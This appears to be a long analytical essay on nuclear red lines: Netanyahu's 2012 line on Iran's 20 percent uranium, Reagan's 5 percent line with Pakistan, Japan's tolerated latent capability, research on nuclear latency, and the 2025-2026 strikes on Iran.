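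Netanyahu's line directly challenged President Obama's, which was set at a finished weapon and so depended on someone noticing the last steps in time. Netanyahu said the relevant question was not when Iran would get the bomb but at what stage others could no longer stop it. He praised the intelligence agencies but said they were not foolproof, since for more than two years they had not known that Iran was building a huge enrichment plant under a mountain.

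The IAEA report supports the contrast between plants and workshops. Inspectors could account for Iran's 20 percent gas to a tenth of a kilogram, but they could not get into a building at Parchin, a military site where, according to member states, Iran had installed a large steel vessel for explosives experiments. After the agency first asked for access, satellite images showed that Iran had demolished five other structures there, scraped the ground over a wide area and shrouded the building. Iran called the allegation of nuclear work "baseless". Much later, Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* made the same point, noting that a state can make weapon components on a laboratory scale.

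However, Netanyahu's example of an intelligence failure was an enrichment plant, the site at Fordow, near Qom. If Iran could hide its construction for two years, it might hide another plant, and inspectors would not count the uranium produced there. Fordow was also less vulnerable than a plant in the open because it was under a mountain. By August 2012, it had produced 65.3 kg of Iran's 189.4 kg of gas enriched to 20 percent, or about a third. The argument therefore supports a more modest claim than Netanyahu's, that a hall full of centrifuges is easier to find than a workshop and that inspectors can measure what it produces once they are inside.

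The speech left the consequence of crossing the line vague. Goldman noted that Netanyahu did not specifically mention a military strike, though he had hinted at one for months. He also gave no explicit assurance that Israel would hold back if Iran stayed below the line. BICOM, a British research centre that promotes understanding of Israel, judged that he was now all but committed to attacking the plants at Natanz and Fordow if Iran reached the line. It also thought he was implying that Israel would not attack if Iran stopped making 20 percent uranium, shipped it abroad or turned it into reactor fuel, even if low-level enrichment continued. Yet Netanyahu said that the time gained should serve to make Iran dismantle its nuclear weapons programme "altogether", so Iran could not be sure that stopping short of the line would satisfy him.

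### When Iran would reach it

BICOM estimated that one bomb would require about 225 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran held about 90 kg in August 2012 and was producing about 15 kg a month. At that rate, the remaining 135 kg would take nine months, so Iran would reach the line in about May 2013, which matches Netanyahu's forecast of spring or summer.

The IAEA's figures are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas, and 225 kg of gas contains about 152 kg of uranium, of which 30.4 kg is uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the extra 5.4 kg allows for what the centrifuges leave in the tails. If the tails are 4.5 percent uranium-235, the formula for feed and product gives 227 kg of gas for one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment.

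The Israeli journalist Ron Ben Yishai, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, counted differently. He set the amount at 260 kg and wrote that Iran had already amassed about 200 kg. The 200 kg is close to the 189.4 kg that Iran had ever enriched to 20 percent. Of that total, the IAEA listed 96.3 kg as fed into conversion, which turns the gas into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. Iran had diluted another 1.6 kg and kept 91.4 kg in storage as gas. At 15 kg a month from mid-August 2012, Iran would reach the line many months sooner if everything it had produced counted than if only the stored gas did.

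| What counts toward the line | Amount in August 2012 | Date of reaching 225 kg | Date of reaching 260 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent gas in storage | 91.4 kg | Mid-May 2013 | Late July 2013 |
| All 20 percent gas ever produced | 189.4 kg | Late October 2012 | Early January 2013 |

Netanyahu's forecast fits only the gas in storage, which suggests that he did not count material that Iran had converted. The forecast also assumes that conversion would stop. Between May and August, Iran converted more than it produced. According to the news agency IPS, it turned 53.3 kg into fuel, and the stored gas fell from 101 kg to 91.4 kg. If Iran had continued to convert more than it produced, it would never have reached the line.

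Critics disagreed about whether one bomb's worth was the right amount. Arms Control Wonk argued that it was too much, because Iran probably already had enough for a realistic first weapon. Whether it did depends on the weapon's design. Further enriching 91.4 kg of gas would have yielded roughly 11 to 14 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is more than the 7 kg that some experts consider enough for a low-yield device but less than the 16 kg that Iran Watch assumes for each core.

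Allison, writing for the Belfer Center, thought the amount was too small. Iran would have to expel the inspectors before rushing to a bomb, which would give Israel and the United States several months and a credible reason to attack. He also doubted that any state would take this risk for a single weapon. It would wait until it had enough material for about six, so that it could test one and still have a deterrent, and he estimated that Iran was at least two years from that point. At 15 kg a month it was seven years away, but Iran was adding centrifuge lines. His case is strong as long as inspectors are present and governments are ready to act on their warnings. The claim that one bomb is useless is weaker, since many analysts believed that North Korea had deterred an attack with one or two untested bombs.

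### Did the line hold?

Iran continued to convert part of its 20 percent gas, and the amount in storage did not reach 225 kg. In November 2013, Iran and six world powers agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal under which Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent. The IAEA (2014) reported the following September that Iran had diluted or converted all of its 20 percent gas.

Iran therefore stayed on the permitted side of the line. By BICOM's account, turning the gas into fuel was one of the ways to comply. It is much harder to show that the speech caused the restraint. The IAEA dates the start of conversion to 17 December 2011, nine months before Netanyahu drew the line, and the stored gas was already shrinking in the summer before the speech. Iran may have been responding to earlier Israeli hints of an attack, or it may have wanted fuel for its research reactor in Tehran. The second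 explanation is weakened by Allison's observation that Iran had already made enough fuel to run the reactor for at least six years, yet had tripled the number of centrifuge lines making more over the previous year.

Conversion was also partly reversible. The Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran*, which covers the August 2013 inspection report, estimated that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas in as little as one to two weeks, though it might lose as much as 60 percent of the material. Inspectors would probably notice, because Iran would have to move the oxide. In August 2012, even recovering all 96.3 kg would not have been enough, since it would have raised the stored gas to only about 188 kg. Recovering 40 percent would have raised it to 130 kg.

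Better centrifuges gave Iran a more useful way around the limit. The Arms Control Association records that Iran had installed 689 advanced IR-2M machines at Natanz by May 2013 and 1,008 by August. They were not yet enriching uranium, and a limit on stored gas did not apply to them. Once running, they would have shortened the time to a bomb even if Iran had not increased its 20 percent stock beforehand.

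Netanyahu had described his line in two ways, as the completion of the medium-enriched stock and as the point at which Iran was "a few months away or a few weeks away" from enough material for a weapon. The two descriptions coincided in 2012 because Iran's centrifuges were slow. With faster machines, Iran could reach the second point while its stock was still well below 225 kg. The line held as a limit on medium-enriched uranium, but it did not stop Iran from getting closer to a bomb.

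### From 20 to 60 percent

After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran rebuilt its stock, resuming enrichment to 20 percent and, in 2021, beginning enrichment to 60 percent. Iran Watch lists 274.5 kg of uranium at 20 percent and 408.6 kg at 60 percent on the eve of the June 2025 strikes. These are weights of uranium, so they are comparable to the 152 kg of uranium in 225 kg of gas. The 20 percent stock alone was 1.8 times that amount. The 60 percent stock contained nearly ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

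By the scheme of the 2012 drawing, Iran began the final stage in 2021, but Israel and the United States did not bomb its enrichment plants until 2025. In the meantime, public argument shifted to whether Iran would enrich to 90 percent. Israel Hayom's *Why it would be better for Israel if Iran enriched to 90%* (2023), an opinion article, called it an illusion to think that holding Iran at 60 percent was meaningful, since the remaining step would take only days or weeks. It argued that the most dangerous moment had come earlier, when the Biden administration did not respond to enrichment at 20 percent. The article says 70 percent of the work is already done at that level, but the correct share is about 90 percent, which strengthens its argument.

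The 90 percent level is not a sharp physical boundary either. The IAEA classes all uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as direct-use material, meaning that a state can make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Iran's medium-enriched uranium in 2012 was just under 20 percent. One cylinder that inspectors checked that April measured 19.2 percent.

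Enriched material is therefore easy to measure but offers few natural stopping points. A state can advance in steps that each look too small to justify a war, a tactic known as salami-slicing. Arms Control Wonk suggested that Netanyahu aimed to prevent this, and that for this purpose the line only had to be at a distinct, recognisable point. A bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium was such a point in 2012, when Netanyahu had just announced it to the world. By 2021 it no longer was, and Iran passed it without the response that BICOM had expected.

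### Reagan's line at 5 percent

The United States had drawn a line at enriched uranium almost three decades before the UN speech, and Pakistan had crossed it. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) contains the declassified papers. In 1982 President Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, that aid would end if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a nuclear device. In 1984 Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, a level suited to reactor fuel. Officials in Washington wanted to get the promise in writing and to warn Zia what would follow if he broke it.

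The agencies disagreed about the warning. The Pentagon preferred to say that a violation would have "the gravest impact", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted an explicit threat to end aid. Its director, Kenneth Adelman, wrote to Reagan on 4 September that the State Department's draft might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began, in effect, to stockpile nuclear weapons.

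Reagan took the softer course in his letter of 12 September 1984. He thanked Zia for the assurance and wrote that enrichment above 5 percent "would have the same significance" and "the same implications for our security program and relationship" as the other activities they had discussed, such as reprocessing without inspections. A reader who remembered the warning of 1982 could infer that aid was at stake, but Reagan did not say so. Hinton, who was to deliver the letter, had talking points that did not mention penalties, and he was to assure Zia of full American commitment to their common effort in Afghanistan.

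Zia replied on 7 November that Pakistan did not intend to make a nuclear device and would do nothing to embarrass the administration, but he did not mention the 5 percent threshold. National Security Council staff found the letter disappointing and wanted limits they could verify. Their memo mistakenly gave the threshold as 3 percent, and Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, thought "we were in good shape" with the supposed 3 percent commitment. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

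By June 1986 Adelman was telling the White House that Zia had "lied to us again" about the 5 percent limit. He warned that without real pressure Zia would conclude he could lie "with impunity", according to papers published by the Wilson Center. Aid continued until 1990, even though Armacost confronted Zia in 1987 over enrichment above 90 percent. The Pressler amendment, the law then in force, set no limit on enrichment.

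Reagan's line was weaker than Netanyahu's in several respects. It named an enrichment level but no quantity, so a plant making reactor fuel could cross it by briefly exceeding its intended level. At Natanz, the IAEA found a few particles enriched above 5 percent and attributed them to centrifuges starting up. Reagan also set out his line in a secret letter, though its contents soon leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*. Most importantly, inspectors had no access to Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia could deny what only American intelligence had detected, whereas the IAEA regularly reported Iran's enrichment levels.

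Adelman and Armacost were already convinced that Pakistan had broken the 5 percent limit, so better inspection would probably not have saved it. The obstacle was the likely effect of the penalty. In a September 1985 assessment summarised by Burr, the CIA predicted that if Washington cut aid over the nuclear programme, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and intensify work on the bomb.

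## Why is Japan's latent capability tolerated when Iran's is not?

On 21 September 2012, six days before Netanyahu drew his red line at the United Nations, the US Senate voted 90–1 to reject any policy of containing an Iran with a "nuclear weapons capability". Under a broad definition of that phrase, Japan has had the same capability for decades. It enriches uranium and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, yet no American president has threatened to bomb its nuclear plants.

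### A trigger that nobody defined

The full text of the resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing the Sense of Congress Regarding the Nuclear Program* (2012), does not define "capability". Senators who voted for it interpreted the word differently. Al Franken used the definition of the Director of National Intelligence, who had testified in 2009 that an effective capability has three parts: producing fissile material, having the means to deliver a weapon, and designing, building and testing the warhead. Franken reasoned that preventing Iran from achieving all three amounted to preventing an Iranian weapon, so the Senate was only repeating Obama's policy.

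Joseph Lieberman, one of the three original sponsors, took capability to mean having the components to produce a weapon. In The Forward's *Tough Senate Bill Takes Aim at Iran*, he called this a "more real" standard than waiting for Iran to have weapons. The CIA's definition, quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *There's a Fine Line, Mr. Romney* (2012), was even looser. It required only the "knowledge, infrastructure, and materiel" to begin making weapons if the government chose to. The center estimated that a state at that stage would still need several years to finish a bomb and a warhead for a missile. A red line at that stage would therefore commit the United States to a strike years earlier than Obama's red line would.

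Iran may already have crossed the Senate's "capability" red line before the vote. JTA's *Senate Overwhelmingly Endorses 'Capability' Red Line on Iran* (2012) reported that a number of experts thought so. If they were right, the threat came too late to deter Iran from crossing the line. The Forward pointed out that in that case the resolution amounted to a call for immediate action.

The sponsors did not want to authorise a war, and the final text expressly does not authorise force. To win Democratic votes, they deleted a clause stating that the United States had the power to prevent Iran from gaining a nuclear weapons capability. Rand Paul, who cast the only vote against, still argued that a country that vows never to contain an enemy is vowing to strike first. He thought similar vows about Pakistan or North Korea would have led to preemptive war.

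Mitt Romney alternated between drawing the red line at possession of a weapon and drawing it at the capability to build one. In March he told AIPAC that Iran must have neither the bomb nor the capacity to make one. In September he told ABC that his red line was that Iran "may not have a nuclear weapon", and agreed that this was the same as Obama's line. His spokeswoman then said, incorrectly, that he had referred to a weapons capacity. Later that month he reportedly told a group of rabbis that "the red line is nuclear capability". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Candidates on U.S.-Iran Policy*, he was still calling a nuclear-capable Iran unacceptable in the last debate, on 22 October, though he broadly agreed with Obama about sanctions.

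Obama also saw a danger in capability. In April 2012, in a remark the senators quoted, he suggested that Iran might acquire the capacity to build weapons and then "hold off right at the edge" to avoid further sanctions. Analysts call this hedging, or deliberately keeping the option of a weapon open without building one. Obama thought that if Iran hedged while flouting international resolutions, it could still destabilise the region and trigger an arms race.

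In the preamble to the Senate resolution, the senators objected to Iran's deceptive nuclear work since at least the late 1980s, its failure to comply with Security Council demands to suspend enrichment, its support for terrorist groups and its threats against Israel. All of these concern Iran's conduct, and a state with the same nuclear facilities might have done none of them.

### What Japan has

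Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Most of it is in Britain and France, whose plants separated it from Japanese spent fuel. The last column divides each amount by 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium.

| Location | Separated plutonium | Significant quantities |
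|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 kg | About 1,240 |
| France | 12,788 kg | About 1,600 |
| United Kingdom | 21,693 kg | About 2,710 |
| Total | 44,392 kg | About 5,550 |

*Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an opinion article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, equates Japan's total plutonium stock with about 5,500 warheads. That figure overstates what Japan could build soon, because 78 percent of the plutonium is in other countries. Measured in significant quantities, the domestic stock is still more than a hundred times Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium before the June 2025 strikes, which contained roughly ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

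None of the plutonium stored in Japan is ready to go into a bomb. About 7 tonnes is mainly mixed-oxide powder, in which plutonium is blended with uranium, and nearly all the rest is in finished fuel. To make a weapon, technicians would have to separate the plutonium chemically and turn it into metal. Only 67 percent of the plutonium is fissile isotopes, compared with well over 90 percent in plutonium made for weapons. That would complicate the design, but the US Department of Energy has long held that a state can make a bomb from reactor plutonium.

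Japan's domestic plutonium stock grew from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes during 2025, although Japan separated none that year. The increase came from French-made reactor fuel that a utility shipped to the Takahama power station. The delivery contained about 160 significant quantities of plutonium. An ordinary fuel delivery could therefore cross a red line based on the amount of plutonium inside a country.

Japan's enrichment capacity of 75,000 SWU a year could produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in 26 days, under the same idealised assumptions used in estimates of Iran's breakout time.

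Reprocessing is in much worse shape. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists the plant at Tokai as under decommissioning and its much larger successor at Rokkasho as under construction. Work at Rokkasho began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) describes test runs from 2006 to 2008 that exposed problems in turning the waste into glass, followed by the Fukushima accident and new safety standards. It also attributes the delay to a lack of expertise at the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, most of whose senior executives come from shareholding companies.

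The operator has postponed completion 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, but Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the governor of Aomori, the plant's prefecture, as saying that it "will definitely be delayed" again. The central government insists that the date stands. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator plans to produce the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. That would be 400 significant quantities a year, from 400 tonnes of spent fuel. Nuclear Engineering International gives the plant's maximum capacity as 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

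Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has also promised to reduce its stock. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) nevertheless says the stock could reach 45.0 tonnes by March 2029, because the Rokkasho reprocessing plant may recover up to 1.4 tonnes in fiscal 2028, while the utilities plan to use none. The commission calls such an increase temporary, saying plutonium takes about four years to get from the plant to a power station as fuel.

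Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb vary widely. In 2016, Vice President Joe Biden said he had told Chinese president Xi Jinping that Japan could do it "virtually overnight". In 2006, the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government paper which estimated that even a prototype warhead would take three to five years. Biden was making a diplomatic point, and the government paper may also have been leaked for a purpose. But the longer estimate takes into account engineering work that can't be judged from the size of Japan's nuclear material stocks. Japan has no publicly known warhead design or test programme.

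The definitions of capability from the 2012 debate can therefore be compared for the two countries.

| Definition of capability | Iran in 2012 | Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA: knowledge, infrastructure and materiel to begin | Yes, by some accounts | Yes |
| Lieberman: components to produce a weapon | Not shown | Not shown |
| Director of National Intelligence: material, delivery, and a designed and tested warhead | No | No |

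A definition of threshold capability loose enough to cover Iran in 2012 also covers Japan. Tightening it to exclude Japan would have excluded Iran too and made the trigger almost the same as possession, so Franken's point would hold.

### The option Japan kept

In December 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these Three Non-Nuclear Principles in a 1971 resolution, but they remain a policy, so a later government can change them without amending a statute. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 separately restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

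In a September 1969 paper quoted by Global Times, some Foreign Ministry officials advised that while Japan followed a policy of not having nuclear weapons, it should take care "to maintain always and not to restrict" its economic and technological potential to produce them. The newspaper calls this an undeclared fourth principle. Global Times has an interest in portraying Japan as a danger, and an internal planning paper is weaker evidence than a government decision. Still, the advice closely fits the definition of hedging, because it recommends preserving, for its own sake, the potential to make weapons.

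It is less clear how much of Japan's later programme followed from that advice. Japan has little domestic fuel, so it had commercial reasons to enrich uranium and reuse plutonium. A state that mainly wanted a quick route to a bomb would be unlikely to accept about 33 years of delays at Rokkasho or keep most of its plutonium in Europe. The plants would give Japan the option of making a bomb whether or not anyone built them for that purpose.

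The principles have come under pressure since Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in 2025. Before taking office, she had long advocated revising the ban on introducing nuclear weapons. A photograph in Sun (2026), *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, shows survivors of the atomic bombings and other groups protesting outside parliament in November 2025 over her criticism of the traditional policy. In June 2026 her coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban, and from July her defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, repeatedly said that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo". According to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing a Japanese newspaper, Takaichi told parliament in October that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss their wording in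 three security documents due by the end of the year.

By November the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to Katsuya Okada, who as foreign minister in 2010 told a parliamentary committee that if Japan's security depended on a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide at the risk of its political future. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) says a senior official publicly backed writing such an exception into the documents. Late in the month, Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) relayed a report that the government might delete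 its commitment to the non-nuclear principles from the preamble to its arms-export rules.

The proposed exception concerns American weapons, and Japan's government has not proposed producing or possessing its own. Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang*, a Bulgarian news report, makes that distinction while describing North Korea's claim that Japan is seeking a nuclear arsenal. The exception would not increase Japan's plutonium stock, but it could change how other governments judge Japan's intentions, and so how they regard its existing plants.

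### Why Washington accepts it

Inspection is the most obvious difference between Japan and Iran. Japan accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and has adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. In June 2026 the agency reported no indication of diversion or undeclared activity in Japan and concluded that all of the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use during 2025, a conclusion it has never reached about Iran.

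However, inspectors cannot measure the plutonium in a large plant perfectly. At Japan's reprocessing sites in 2025, the measured stock was 3.2 kg below the recorded amount. The Cabinet Office explains that such gaps can come from measurement error or from plutonium sticking to equipment. The 2025 gap was less than half a significant quantity, but the plants were idle. If Rokkasho handled 3.2 tonnes a year, a one percent error would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities. Japan publishes more detail than international guidelines require, but Hajime Matsukubo, in *Reference Material*, complains that the accounts have combined different operators' holdings since 2022, and expects the accounts to become less clear if Rokkasho opens.

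Inspection also cannot guarantee much warning. Sagan (2010) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who spoke of "virtual nuclear weapons States" and in 2006 called enrichment and reprocessing plants "quite difficult" to verify and the conversion time "very short". A state can report its material honestly until the day it decides to use it. If inspection is the reason for tolerating Japan, the rule should forbid capability that inspectors cannot check. Such a rule would have allowed Iran to enrich on the same terms as Japan. The Senate's resolution did not offer this, and the American demand for zero enrichment in 2025 ruled it out.

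Japan's alliance with the United States reduces its reasons to build a bomb, because Washington promises to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The alliance also gives Washington a way to pressure Japan short of war. Under a nuclear cooperation agreement in force since 1988, the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel subject to American controls. Either side can now end the agreement on six months' notice, whereas Washington has no comparable arrangement with Iran that it could withdraw.

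But an alliance with the United States is not enough to secure its consent to reprocessing. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea, which it was also committed to defend, to abandon the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The Carter administration also resisted the start of reprocessing at Tokai before reaching a compromise with Japan. A rule based on alliance would also depend on a relationship that can change faster than a plant can. If Japan lost confidence in American protection, its plutonium would immediately become more worrying, even though nothing observable about the plutonium had changed.

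Iran's record probably explains more of the difference. Its government concealed the construction of enrichment plants, and in 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear device". The 1969 paper shows an interest in keeping Japan's options open, but there is no comparable public evidence that Japan worked on a warhead or hid a plant. A rule based on this difference would make concealment or weapons work the trigger. Its drawback is that it would count a state's past against it long after the state had changed. A bad record need not be permanent, however. Brazil ran a secret enrichment programme under military rule but later opened its plants to inspection. Other governments accepted the change, and Brazil enriches uranium today without facing threats of attack.

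The remaining possibility is that Washington simply favours its friends. Earlier cases partly support this. American presidents let aid to Pakistan continue despite clear evidence of weapons work, and they declined to penalise Israel for an undeclared arsenal. Favouritism explains Japan's treatment less well, because Japan was more open than either country and still had to negotiate for consent to reprocess. China and North Korea, both rivals of Japan, see its plants differently. Global Times already calls Japan a threshold state in technological terms and places it one step from a nuclear red line. If one government may attack a rival for its capability alone, others can claim the same right, and Japan's plants would meet a capability test set by Beijing at least as easily as Iran's plants met the Senate's.

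No single explanation is sufficient, but Japan's clean inspection record and lack of known weapons work would together distinguish it from Iran even for an observer who favoured neither country. Japan's alliance with the United States explains why Washington went further and gave its consent. These reasons all depend on facts other than the plants and material a country has, so a rule based only on capability cannot take them into account.

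### What research on latency finds

Japan is one of many countries that have had the capacity to build nuclear weapons without building them. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had this capacity at some point between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten went on to build a bomb. Political scientists call the capacity nuclear latency and usually measure it by whether a state has plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, compare the 31 with 13 states that have ever been armed. Their count is 13 rather than ten presumably because it includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons without building their own.

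A red line at any enrichment or reprocessing plant would thus have applied to 21 countries that never built a weapon, about two-thirds of the total. The other third is not the probability that a new plant today would lead to a bomb, because some of the ten countries that did build weapons built their plants after deciding to make them, and for that purpose, while some of the 21 might have built weapons if others had not intervened. Many of the plants were also small, so a country with a laboratory experiment counts as latent, as does one planning to separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year.

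Researchers have recorded some of the distinctions that a pure capability rule ignores. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* covers 253 plants and notes whether each had a military purpose, whether the state may have built it in secret, and whether it received foreign help. A red line could depend on the first two facts, though outsiders often learn them only years later. Capability can also be overstated. Sagan criticises a 2005 Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. The claim confused a broad technical base with a nearly finished programme.

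The number of latent states may also rise for reasons unrelated to weapons. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute of international studies, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against interrupted fuel supplies. Their motive is commercial, but they would be building the same kind of plant as a state that wants the option of making weapons.

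Scholars dispute whether latency protects the state that has it. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann uses statistical analysis and case studies to argue that it can deter attacks. A potential attacker may fear that the target will respond by building nuclear weapons, will retaliate with them later, or already has one in secret. Fuhrmann also finds that latency can provoke arms races and preventive attacks, particularly when others believe that the state is seeking a bomb, so restraint makes latency relatively safe for its owner.

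In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used statistical data to ask whether latent states enjoy advantages like those of nuclear weapons, and found little support for the idea that latency reliably deters. The effect is hard to measure, partly because states do not acquire these plants at random. A state with dangerous neighbours has more reason to seek latency and is also more likely to be attacked, so a simple comparison can make latency look less protective than it is. It can also make latency look more protective than it is, because rich and well-defended states such as Japan can more easily afford the plants, and their allies may deter their enemies.

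In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran to examine whether states can extract concessions by threatening to build a bomb. He argues that more capability does not always bring more leverage, because a state with too little cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb and one with too much struggles to convince others that it won't. In his account, leverage is greatest around the point at which a state becomes able to produce fissile material. The strictest capability red line would fall at the same point, so if he is right, it would forbid a rival from reaching the position in which it had the most bargaining leverage.

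There is some evidence that other governments bargain with latent states. Using records of diplomatic events, Mattiacci and colleagues found a significant correlation between openly held, laboratory-scale plants and American cooperative overtures. They argue that uncertainty about a state's intentions gives Washington a reason to court some latent states, though not all. The correlation does not show that the plants caused the overtures, since Washington may have been more willing to let its partners build such plants.

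Iran is a difficult case for the view that latency deters, because Israel and the United States attacked its plants in June 2025, when its breakout time was at most a matter of weeks. The attack is consistent with Fuhrmann's theory if both governments believed that Iran was moving toward a weapon. On Volpe's account, a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would have made any Iranian promise to stop harder to believe. The attack fits Mehta and Whitlark's doubts about deterrence whatever the two governments believed, but one attack cannot settle whether latency usually deters, since any attacks it prevented would have left no record.

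## Which trigger did the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 enforce?

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the twelve-day campaign. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. There is no public evidence that Iran had a nuclear weapon on either date, so neither attack enforced a red line at possession. It is harder to say which earlier trigger they enforced, because both governments had described their limits in several ways.

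### What Iran had crossed by June 2025

Just before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, notes that this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Three enrichment plants were known to be running. Iran declared a fourth, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first.

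American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to turn this material into a bomb. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) quotes her adding that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In June, when reporters asked President Donald Trump about her testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said." According to KMJ, a California radio station, he thought Iran was "very close" to having a weapon.

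The Trump administration had declared two limits. One was the familiar promise that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon. The other came in May 2025, when Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that any enrichment was a red line. This was stricter than the 2015 nuclear agreement, which let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, and stricter than Netanyahu's 2012 line, which BICOM had understood to allow low-level enrichment.

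A limit of zero needs no agreed quantity or percentage, and a state cannot approach it in small steps, because the first working centrifuge crosses it. But Iran had been enriching uranium for years when Witkoff spoke, so his threat could not deter it from starting, only press it to stop, which political scientists call compellence. It is usually harder than deterrence because the rival has to give up something it already has, in public and under threat.

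Israel gave a different reason. In an address on 13 June, Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. If he was right, Israel was acting on an Iranian decision to build a weapon, the same signal Obama's policy had depended on. Gabbard's testimony conflicts with this claim, unless Iran made the decision between March and June. When the fighting ended, Netanyahu said in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* (2025) that Israel had removed two existential threats, one from nuclear weapons and the other from 20,000 ballistic missiles.

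The only nuclear triggers Iran had clearly crossed were those set at enrichment and at enriched material. The targets fit these triggers. American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be enriching uranium. However, Iran had crossed these lines long before June 2025, so they do not explain why the attack came then. The timing must have depended on something else, such as the weapons work Netanyahu alleged, the state of the negotiations or the chance of success.

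The IAEA and Western governments believe that the bulk of Iran's most highly enriched uranium also survived the attack. Diplomats told Reuters that Iran had stored much of it in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which appears to have escaped destruction.

### The war of February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met on 26 February 2026 without a breakthrough, and two days later Trump announced "major combat operations" in Iran. Ward (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States and Israel had repeatedly warned that they would strike again if Iran pressed ahead with its nuclear and missile programmes, so the declared trigger was a resumption of work on those programmes.

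In his address, which CTV News published in full, Trump said that after the June strikes he had warned Iran never to resume its pursuit of nuclear weapons. He accused it of trying to rebuild the programme and of developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. He also promised to destroy Iran's navy and stop its proxies from attacking American forces, and he told Iranians to take over their government. Iran could have met every nuclear demand and still faced most of these complaints.

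In his longer address, also published by CTV News, Netanyahu accused Iran of planning to rebuild its nuclear and missile capabilities underground. "If we do not stop them now, they will become invulnerable," he said. In 2012 he had argued that enrichment plants were the right place for a red line because Israel could still hit them. By 2026 he was citing the prospect of losing that ability as a reason to attack.

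A red line set at the depth the attacker's bombs can reach is difficult to obey, because the rival does not know that depth. A state whose plants have just been bombed also has an obvious reason to dig, whatever it plans to do underground. On the same day, Netanyahu issued a shorter message in which he spoke of possession. Daily Sabah's *Netanyahu says US, Israel attacked Iran to ‘remove existential threat’* quotes him as saying that Iran must not be allowed to "arm itself with nuclear weapons".

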